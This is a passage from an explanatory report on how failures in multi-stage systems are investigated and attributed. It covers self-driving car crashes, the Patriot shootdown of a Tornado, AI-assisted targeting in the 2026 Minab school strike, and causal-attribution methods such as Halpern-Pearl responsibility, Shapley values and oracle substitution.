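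Koopman also thinks that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman, partly because Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. But she entered the robotaxi's lane at that moment, so the car would have needed to react instantly. There is a better argument that it should have slowed down earlier. The robotaxi had sped up while she was crossing its lane because it predicted that she would be gone in time. It then tracked her as she stopped in front of the approaching Nissan. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for permission from Cruise's remote assistance staff before making the second movement. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

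Both investigations have limits. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not review the company's overall safety systems or culture. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and as Smith (2024) pointed out, the law firm's report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The report is still quite critical of Cruise. The firm found that more than 100 employees had information about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials, but that Cruise's representatives did not mention it and instead relied on a video, which poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing properly. The two reports explain well how the car came to drag the woman, but they explain much less about why Cruise put a car with these weaknesses on the road.

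### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

The Patriot air defence system followed programmed rules, but the battery was still a pipeline. Its radar tracked an object, a computer classified it, an electronic check was meant to establish whether it was friendly, and a crew decided whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings on the shooting down of a Tornado by a Patriot battery. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when the Patriot's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

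The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The electronic check should still have saved the aircraft. The battery sent out an encrypted signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that its transponder, the device that answers, had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. A power failure might have prevented both replies, but the board still counted the missing code as a factor. The lack of a reply could mean an enemy missile, a broken transponder or a missing code, but the classification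 rules treated it as a sign of an enemy missile.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

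The board gave the immediate cause as the Patriot missile hitting the aircraft, which explains little. Its eight contributory factors are more informative:

- the classification criteria
- the rules of engagement
- the Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's isolation from the wider command
- its identification procedures
- the Tornado's faulty transponder
- the planning of air routes and airspace
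- misleading instructions to aircrew

A British minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, likewise said that "no single cause was to blame". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command said the failed transponder had led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The two countries agreed on these facts, but the Americans emphasised the British transponder, which the British board listed as one of eight factors.

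Unlike in the other two accidents, the investigators found a broken component, the transponder. The classifier applied its criteria correctly, and the crew obeyed their rules. But repairing that transponder would not fix the pipeline, which could still kill a friendly aircrew if another aircraft's transponder lost power.

American reviews of the Patriot's record in the war found problems beyond the transponder. According to SpaceNews, the main conclusions of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, were that the Patriot had too much autonomy, that identification worked poorly, and that the military could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted two friendly-fire incidents, or 18% of the Patriot's engagements. That rate is alarming, though very uncertain because it implies only about eleven engagements.

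Training was part of the explanation. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied". In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, an account of the Army laboratory's review, a general complains of the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". The laboratory's team also blamed "undisciplined automation" during the Patriot's development, which puts part of the responsibility on its designers.

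### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory for accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact badly. Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events that starts with something breaking, and Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that this explanation misses such accidents. One example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Its software probably mistook vibrations from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

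Leveson's alternative, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a program, a person, a company or a regulator. It has certain limits to enforce, such as keeping a car from hitting people. It gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on its own model of whatever it controls. Control can fail in four ways:

- the controller does not give a command that safety requires
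- it gives an unsafe command
- it gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops a command too soon or continues it too long

This often happens because the controller's model no longer matches reality, perhaps due to missing or wrong feedback. An investigator using STAMP therefore asks what each controller was supposed to do, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. The answers below for the Uber crash are based on the NTSB's findings.

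| Controller | What it had to do | How control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake or steer in time | It lost the woman's earlier positions, recognised the danger late and then held back braking |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | She was looking at her phone, and the alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's managers | Keep operators attentive and guard against the software's weaknesses | They rarely checked the recordings, removed the second operator and left the Volvo's braking off |
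| Arizona and the federal regulator | Make sure that companies tested safely | Arizona had no safety review before testing, and the federal regulator's safety assessments were voluntary |

The method is good at showing how the software and the operator depended on each other as safeguards. The software paused partly to give the operator time to act, but after 73 trips she had reason to expect that it would handle problems. She received no signal when the software depended on her to act.

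The NTSB's recommendations also fit STAMP better than they fit the board's finding of probable cause. The probable cause concerns the operator, but the board addressed all six recommendations to organisations: Uber, Arizona, the federal regulator and an association of state motor vehicle authorities.

STAMP adds less to the explanation of the classifier's failure. The classifier failed for more than five seconds to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, which is a weakness in one component that an ordinary engineering review could find. This can be described in STAMP's terms as a controller with a wrong model, but so can almost any failure, which makes the theory's fit with the Uber crash only weak evidence for it.

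A better test is whether fixing the interactions would have prevented the crash. Volvo's simulation suggests that it would, since leaving the factory braking on usually prevented the crash without any change to Uber's classifier. In Uber's own simulation, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is harder to interpret, because the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian and also allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The earlier braking could have come from a better component, a better connection between components, or both.

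### Does this spread blame too thinly?

A common objection to systems accounts of accidents is that if everyone contributed, nobody is responsible. The operator can blame Uber, Uber can blame the operator, and both can blame Arizona. A company may also welcome a finding that its accident had no single root cause, especially when the finding comes from a firm it hired. Investigators who list many factors also rarely identify which ones mattered most. The Tornado board listed the rules for firing a missile alongside the instructions to aircrew, without indicating how much weight each deserves.

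Leveson argues that investigators who look for someone to blame tend to stop too soon. If Uber had replaced its operator and changed nothing else, the next operator would have sat alone in a car that still discarded old positions and paused before braking. Explaining an accident is also different from deciding who should be punished or pay. A systems account can still be specific about people. It sets out what each controller had to do, and so shows that Uber's managers could have caught operators using their phones but rarely checked. An account that covered only the operator would have missed this.

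This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the factors. For that, it is more useful to ask who already knew about the danger and could have dealt with it than to ask which single change would have prevented the accident. In Tempe, either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have been enough. Uber's training prepared operators for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians routinely, yet the software's design made no allowance for them. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying that the problem behind the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents was "not exactly a surprise". The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a "robust fix".

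Questions like these lead back to decisions made long before the accident. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, argues that the two dominant explanations overlook how armed forces acquire and develop software. The Patriot shootdowns are one of its four cases. STAMP can include such decisions because it also counts the people who buy and design a system as controllers. But investigators can examine them only if their scope allows it. The NTSB examined Uber's management as well as its car, so it could trace the operator's inattention to the company's safety culture. Exponent's scope excluded Cruise's safety culture, so it traced the dragging only as far as the collision software and the map.

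## What is known about the Minab school strike and the targeting chain behind it?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The US military was planning strikes with the AI-based Maven Smart System, and critics soon suspected that AI had chosen the school.

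The Pentagon had not published findings on the Minab strike by late October 2026, so most accounts of how the school became a target rely on unnamed officials. Investigators did publish their findings on the accidents in Tempe, San Francisco and Kuwait.

### Maven as a pipeline

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI to the armed forces, and its main software platform is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform using public demonstrations and unpublished company documents. The data company Palantir is the integrator, and the US government's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced computer-vision models for the platform. The system can also suggest targets, according to the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti,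 2026).

| Stage | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | Finds objects in satellite and drone images, labels them and draws a yellow box around possible targets |
| Analysts | Check the labels |
| Target suggestions | Software proposes sites to strike, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents |
| Strike planning | An algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out a strike, and staff compare them by time, distance and fuel |
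| Approval | A person picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result |

A target does not have to pass through every stage. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from a list that the US has compiled over decades. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains this list, and military lawyers review it. The military compound in Minab was probably on the list, so the first component in this case was probably a database of old intelligence, and computer vision may have played no part.

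Maven's appeal is its speed. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by CSIS, said staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. Moving data by hand is slow, but it may give someone a chance to notice that a target looks wrong. A faster system loses that chance unless its designers add another check.

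### How the school stayed on the list

There is little doubt that the missiles were American, though President Trump blamed Iran. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the head of Central Command conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

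According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the UN mission also concluded that the US had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident during an attack on the military site next door. The missiles therefore seem to have worked, and the mistake came earlier, when someone took the school for a military building.

The US had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, military records still labelled the site as belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Evidence against this label had existed for about ten years. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the building's separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

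In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this detail to the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

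Old images are only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The entrances and the play area were already there by then, so a careful look might have raised doubts even without newer pictures. Albergotti's sources said that officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in the images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters later found the school in Iranian business listings.

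Some staff may have known that the intelligence was out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If this is right, connecting the analyst's tool to the database would have fixed the interface where the analyst's note was lost, but not the military's disregard of warnings it had received.

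Two other checks might have caught the mistake. The first is target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it, although a former senior intelligence official called skipping it on the first day of a campaign unthinkable. Vetting might still have missed the school if the vetters had relied on the same stale records, which would be a common-cause failure. The second is a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

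### Were people or AI to blame?

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti's sources blamed it on the many people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought these people had made an error that AI would probably have avoided, because AI can take in far more information. A closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary, they said that the system had recommended the school's site as one of the first day's targets, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. A list of proposed targets took minutes to prepare, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

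These accounts mostly fit together. People left the wrong label in the database, Maven recommended a site with that label, and other people accepted the recommendation without finding the error. Albergotti's sources mainly explained how the site got on the list, while Bloomberg's explained how it went from the list to a strike.

Accounts disagree more about whether AI would have avoided the mistake. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven had an opportunity to avoid it but still recommended the site. AI that could have found the school online is of little use if nobody has set it up to look. Albergotti also reports that computer vision can compare old and new satellite images in fine detail, but that reviewers normally request this after noticing an anomaly. This leaves out the sites that most need the comparison, which are those that look normal to a reviewer with outdated information.

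Maven's recommendation software may have met its requirement. If it was designed to recommend military sites from a list, recommending a site labeled as military was correct. If its developers had tested it against the target database, the school would have counted as a correct answer, because the input and the expected answer would both have come from the same wrong label.

Some critics put more of the blame on AI itself. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project, argues that militaries are "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports claims that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and civilian casualties. Some evidence suggests that the detection stage was weak. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects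 correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather.

Errors at that rate could do great damage if later stages relied on them, but the figures are old and concern object recognition in images. The Minab site was probably already on a list, and neither Albergotti nor EconoTimes describes a model mistaking the school for a base. The known facts about this strike therefore don't fit well with the idea that unreliable models compounded each other's errors. They fit better with excessive trust in the system, since a recommendation can mislead people even if the software processed its inputs correctly.

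An earlier attack in Syria is closer to what these critics fear. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the attack, which took place during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, a farm worker who said that his friends had been driving him home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile, which detection accuracy would not measure.

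### What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful record would be the target's history. If planners had included the site in the first day's strikes before Maven recommended it, the recommendation probably made little difference. If the site had been in the database but unused until Maven recommended it, the recommendation and the wrong label were both among the causes of the strike.

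Logs could also show how long staff spent on each target and whether they checked Maven's suggestions less carefully than targets proposed by people. Approvals made while alerts about old intelligence were still open would be stronger evidence that staff trusted Maven too much than a low rejection rate, which could mean that the suggestions were good. To test the theory that the models were unreliable, investigators would need to know whether any model had labelled the building, compared images of it or summarised documents about it, and what the output was.

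It would also help to know how many of the other first-day targets had outdated labels. Striking faster can make a disaster more likely even if AI adds no errors of its own. Suppose one in every 1,000 sites on a target list is really a school or clinic, and planners pick sites at random. A day with 100 strikes then has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one such site, while a day with 1,000 strikes has a 63% chance. A slower campaign might eventually strike the same 1,000 sites, but its staff would have more time to discover the first mistake and recheck the rest of the list.

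David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human process. A person could still have trusted the software too much. Whether a person gave the final order matters less than what they checked and whether they had time to check more, which these accounts leave open.

The Pentagon may already have answers to some of these questions. KEYT reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April 2026. An official said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until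 After the Midterms* (2026). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission still found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Anzalone quotes its conclusions that the US acted with "recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". These conclusions concern what the US as a whole should have verified. They do not establish how much Maven contributed or whether particular commanders are legally responsible.

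### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

A single strike cannot show whether Maven makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. Shabibi studied this question in Somalia, where US special forces received Maven's AI in December 2017. The analysis, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction and found no evidence for the claim that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

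The increase may have had another cause. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly signed a directive that loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that for most of the Obama presidency, the US could target suspected members of the militant group Al Shabab only if it judged them a threat to the United States. Under the new directive, it could kill anyone it deemed a member, with less coordination between military and intelligence agencies. These changes could have led to more strikes, and less careful ones, even without AI.

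The casualty figures are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the US military had acknowledged two. The military's count is too small to show any trend, and even in Airwars' count, a few strikes with many civilian deaths could alter the trend.

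Shabibi's finding of no evidence of a benefit is therefore better supported than any claim that Maven caused the increase. To separate Maven's effect from the effect of the looser rules, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven under the same rules. They can't do this from public information, because the US keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven aided.

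## How can a failure be traced to one component?

Failure attribution is the search for the component, step or interface that explains a system failure. Engineers with access to a pipeline's code and logs can often test a component by replaying the failure with that component repaired and checking whether the final result changes. Nobody outside the US government can rerun the Minab strike with a corrected database to see whether Maven would still have recommended the school. Even when they can run such tests, engineers still have to decide which results would make a component the cause, and the main definitions give different answers even for a pipeline of two components.

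### What makes a component a cause?

In the canyon fire, leaving aside the dispatcher's unread list, the detector gave the thin plume a low score and the selector dropped the alarm. Suppose a proper score would have got the alarm through, and a selector able to recognise smoke at dusk would have kept it despite the low score. Then either repair alone would have been enough.

Suppose another fire burns at dusk, on a ridge. The detector raises an alarm but attaches the wrong patch of the image, showing only bare rock. Even a perfect selector would drop an alarm whose patch shows no smoke. But the real selector classifies all smoke at dusk as dust, so it would have dropped the alarm even with the right patch. Saving this alarm would have required repairing both the detector and the selector.

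The simplest definition is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. Something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, both components caused the loss of the canyon alarm. Oddly, neither caused the loss of the ridge alarm, even though both were faulty, because the alarm would still have been lost if only one of them had been repaired.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, illustrates the same problem with an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote would not change the result, so no vote is a cause under the but-for test. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this by allowing other votes to change before testing each one. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. Every vote for the winner therefore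 counts as a cause. In the ridge fire, the wrong patch and the selector's fault are both causes, because each would have been decisive if the other had been corrected.

In full, Halpern and Pearl's definition has three conditions:

- The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- There is some setting of the other factors, called a contingency, in which changing the cause changes the outcome. The contingency must not alter the outcome while the cause stays as it was, even if the steps in between keep their actual values.
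- The cause contains nothing superfluous. If someone throws a rock at a bottle and sneezes, the sneeze is not part of what broke it.

Chockler and Halpern turn this into a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. In the canyon fire, k is 0, so each component has a degree of 1. In the ridge fire, k is 1, so each has a degree of 1/2. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so a voter has a degree of 1/6.

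Shapley values come from economics, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them here, an engineer repairs the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each repair adds:

share of component i = average over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of components repaired before i, and v is 1 if the pipeline then gets the right result and 0 otherwise. The first repair restores the alarm in the canyon fire, and the second does in the ridge fire, whichever component it fixes. Each component goes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so its share is 1/2 in both fires.

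| Test | Canyon fire (either repair is enough) | Ridge fire (both repairs needed) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

These tests suit different purposes. The but-for test finds each repair that would have prevented this failure on its own, so it is useful to an agency that can afford only one repair.

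The degree of responsibility is useful for finding weak points because it also applies to good outcomes. If three cameras watch the same valley and any one of them would have raised the alarm, each has a degree of 1/3 for the alarm, and the system would still work if two failed. A camera with a degree of 1 has no backup. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it is a poor way to divide the cost of a failure, because the degrees do not add up to 1. In a 6–5 election, for example, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1.

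Shapley shares add up to the total gain from repairing everything, so they suit dividing a bill or a repair budget. However, they are the same for the two fires, which an agency should treat differently. It could choose the cheaper repair after the canyon fire, but paying for only one repair after the ridge fire would have wasted money. Calculating Shapley values also requires a replay for every combination of repairs: 8 for three components and more than a million for twenty.

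### How the model changes the answer

All of these tests depend on how the investigator describes the pipeline. Suppose the detector misses a third fire. The selector still has its fault with smoke at dusk, but it never receives an alarm to drop. In a simple model, the agency misses the fire if either component is faulty. Both are faulty, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, as in the ridge fire. It seems wrong to hold the selector half responsible, though, since it never ran.

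Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is no longer a cause, and Suzy's degree rises to 1. This increase depends on a strange contingency in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses. If the investigator rules this out as unrealistic, Suzy's degree falls back to 1/2.

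For the missed fire, the equivalent is to add a box to the diagram that records whether the selector actually dropped an alarm. The selector's degree of responsibility then falls from 1/2 to 0, and the detector's is either 1 or 1/2. A company could therefore clear its component by adding one box. The more detailed diagram is better here, but the parties to a dispute should agree on the diagram before anyone calculates a score. Although the selector did not cause this loss, it will still drop the next alarm that reaches it at dusk.

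Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what a person knew. It is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

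For the canyon fire, suppose the integrator had thought there was a 2% chance that the selector would drop smoke at dusk. Its degree of blame for installing the selector is 0.02 if calculated from what it believed, but close to 1 if calculated from what it would have learned from the test it was supposed to run. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example of a doctor who should have known about a drug's side effects, and note that a lawyer would argue for the higher figure. They also stress that their definitions ignore a person's intentions and alternatives, so a score is not enough to determine moral responsibility.

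### Blame for breaking a contract

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that considers what is normal, because this affects what people call a cause. For a software component, the obvious standard of normal behaviour is its contract, which states what the component guarantees if its inputs meet stated assumptions.

Gregor Gössler, Daniel Le Métayer and colleagues developed a test for blame on this basis. As *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) describes it, the investigator finds the components that broke their contracts and rewrites the log as if those components had kept them. If the system failure disappears, those components were a necessary cause of it. It is difficult to work out what everything downstream would have done with the corrected outputs. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* reports that an early version of the test missed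 some causes because it did not fully capture how one component affected another. Later versions replace every part of the log that the faulty components might have affected.

*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) works through an example in which a system of three components must output at most 2 but outputs 3. The second component is at fault, because it output 7 when its contract guaranteed at most 3, and its own input was within the agreed range. The last component's output also exceeded the limit in its contract, which was the first component's output of 2. But that limit applies only if both of the last component's inputs are at most 5, and the 7 from the second component broke that condition.

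Contracts help most when a component fails only because it received bad inputs. They work less well for learned components, whose requirements are usually set as averages that allow some failures. A supplier can also avoid blame by promising very little.

Neither component would be at fault in the canyon fire under this test, because neither broke its contract. The fault was in the interface between them, which was the integrator's responsibility.

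### Oracle substitution

Most engineers use a more direct method, oracle substitution, in which they replace a component's output with a correct one and see whether the final result changes. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) explains it with a pipeline that detects Siamese cats. One component finds a cat in a photograph and crops the image around it, and another decides whether the cat is Siamese. If the pipeline misses a Siamese cat and the crop shows only a pile of rocks, "no" is the correct output for the classifier, and the error clearly belongs to the detector. But if the crop shows part of the cat, a skilled person might still recognise the breed, so it is unclear which component caused the error.

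To settle such cases, Ng's procedure for a pipeline of three components takes each wrong result in turn:

1. Replace the first component's output with a perfect one, usually made by hand, and run the other two components on it. If the final result is now right, attribute the error to the first component.
2. Otherwise, replace the second component's output with a perfect one and run the third. If the final result is now right, attribute the error to the second component.
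3. Otherwise, attribute the error to the third component.

If 90 of 100 errors turn out to belong to the detector, the team should probably work on the detector first.

The procedure assigns the failure to the earliest component whose repair is enough to correct the final result. *HPFA* (2026) applies a similar rule to the reasoning steps of language models, and justifies it by treating any later steps that could also be repaired as consequences of the first one. The order also matters in practice, because an engineer who started with the last component would always blame it. Its output is the final result, so replacing that output with a correct one repairs every failure.

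The rule is still partly arbitrary. It assigns the canyon fire entirely to the detector, although repairing the selector would have worked just as well. It assigns the ridge fire entirely to the selector, even though the detector had attached a picture of bare rock, because correcting the patch alone does not save the alarm. Ng acknowledges that the order of testing may slightly change the results when two components work side by side, such as a car detector and a pedestrian detector that both feed a planner. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, also warn that stopping at the first successful repair may bias the blame towards early steps.

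It would be fairer to decide who is at fault by trying every repair separately, as well as the important combinations, and reporting all the results, though a slight bias may not matter when deciding what to work on next. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, varies the model, its instructions and its tools independently, and labels failures "multi-cause or unknown" when it cannot attribute them to just one of these.

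A recent experiment shows how much the choice of method matters. In *Show Me the Answer*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that finds an item, such as the highest bar in a particular chart, on a screen full of charts. The first stage selects the chart and crops the image around it, and the second stage finds the item in the crop. The pipeline failed on 174 of 414 questions. They also ran the second stage on the correct crops, which amounts to an oracle substitution for the first stage. The table covers the 174 failures.

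| First stage's own crop | Correct crop repairs the answer | Correct crop does not repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed its test | 15 | 135 |
| Failed its test | 15 | 9 |

The first stage is to blame for 30 failures and the second for 144 under Ng's rule. Blaming the first stage whenever the crop failed its test would attribute 24 failures to it, but only 15 of those are among the 30. In the other nine, the second stage would have failed even with a correct crop.

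The 15 failures in the top left of the table are especially awkward because both stages passed when tested alone. A crop passed if it overlapped well enough with the correct one, but Zhang and colleagues explain that it could still cut off the relevant item. The fault was in the interface, since the first stage's test did not check for what the second stage needed. They suggest leaving a wider margin around the chart or checking that the crop covers the item.

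Ng's procedure examines only failures, so it would miss cases where correcting the first stage's output turns a right answer into a wrong one. Of the 240 questions that the pipeline got right, the second stage failed on 18 when it received the correct crop. A perfect first stage would therefore correct 30 wrong answers but make 18 right ones wrong, raising accuracy only from 58% to 61%.

Oracle substitution can also show how much of a pipeline's poor performance comes from inherited errors. In *PCFBench* (2026), which tests AI models on the design of photonic devices, GPT-4o-mini's end-to-end score rose from 0.215 to 0.380 when each stage received correct information from upstream instead of the model's own earlier answers. Inherited errors had lowered the score considerably, but the model still did poorly without them.

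Substitution requires someone who knows the correct output. A person can draw a box around smoke, but nobody may know the best order to give every fire crew on a bad day. The method also works poorly when a connection between components is missing. Ng describes a self-driving car whose planner receives the positions of cars and pedestrians but not the lane markings. Even if each component did as well as a person could with the same inputs, the car would still drive badly. Ng advises redesigning the pipeline in such a case, because improving the existing components won't supply the missing information.

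### Repairing a captioning system by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, carried out an early and unusually thorough study of this kind. They worked with a system that wrote captions for photographs in three stages:

- A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
- A language model used the words to write 500 likely captions, without seeing the image.
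- A reranker chose the caption that best matched the image.

A single model can now do all of this, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The method would still work for any pipeline whose intermediate outputs people can understand.

Paid online workers rated the captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. Other workers then made the repairs. They corrected the detector's list of words and marked any of the language model's captions that made no sense or were badly written, which the researchers then removed. They also looked at each image and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each repair, the researchers ran the rest of the pipeline and had workers rate the new captions. The whole process cost $1,850.

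| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had wrongly expected repairs to the detector to help more than repairs to the reranker. Their mistake is a good reason to run the experiment, since even the people who built a system can misjudge which component limits its performance.

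However, the repairs behind these figures were not equivalent. Workers who repaired the reranker saw the image and chose the final caption from ten candidates, so they came close to doing the whole task. Workers who repaired the language model did not see the image and could only reject captions, not write better ones. The 3% therefore measures the benefit of filtering the language model's captions better. A better language model might have helped much more, and Nushi and colleagues concluded that improvements to the detector should come with a more capable language model.

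Nushi and colleagues also describe why looking at the outputs is often not enough to assign blame. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a modest score of 0.57, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. The quality of each component's work depends on its input, so nobody can judge a component without separating its own errors from those it received. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement. They suggest repairing components together as well as separately. If two repairs have no effect separately but a large effect together, as in the ridge fire, the components are entangled.

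The three repairs did not interact much on average. Their separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained by making all three together. But repairs can still interact strongly in individual images, and in some images a correct repair made the caption worse.

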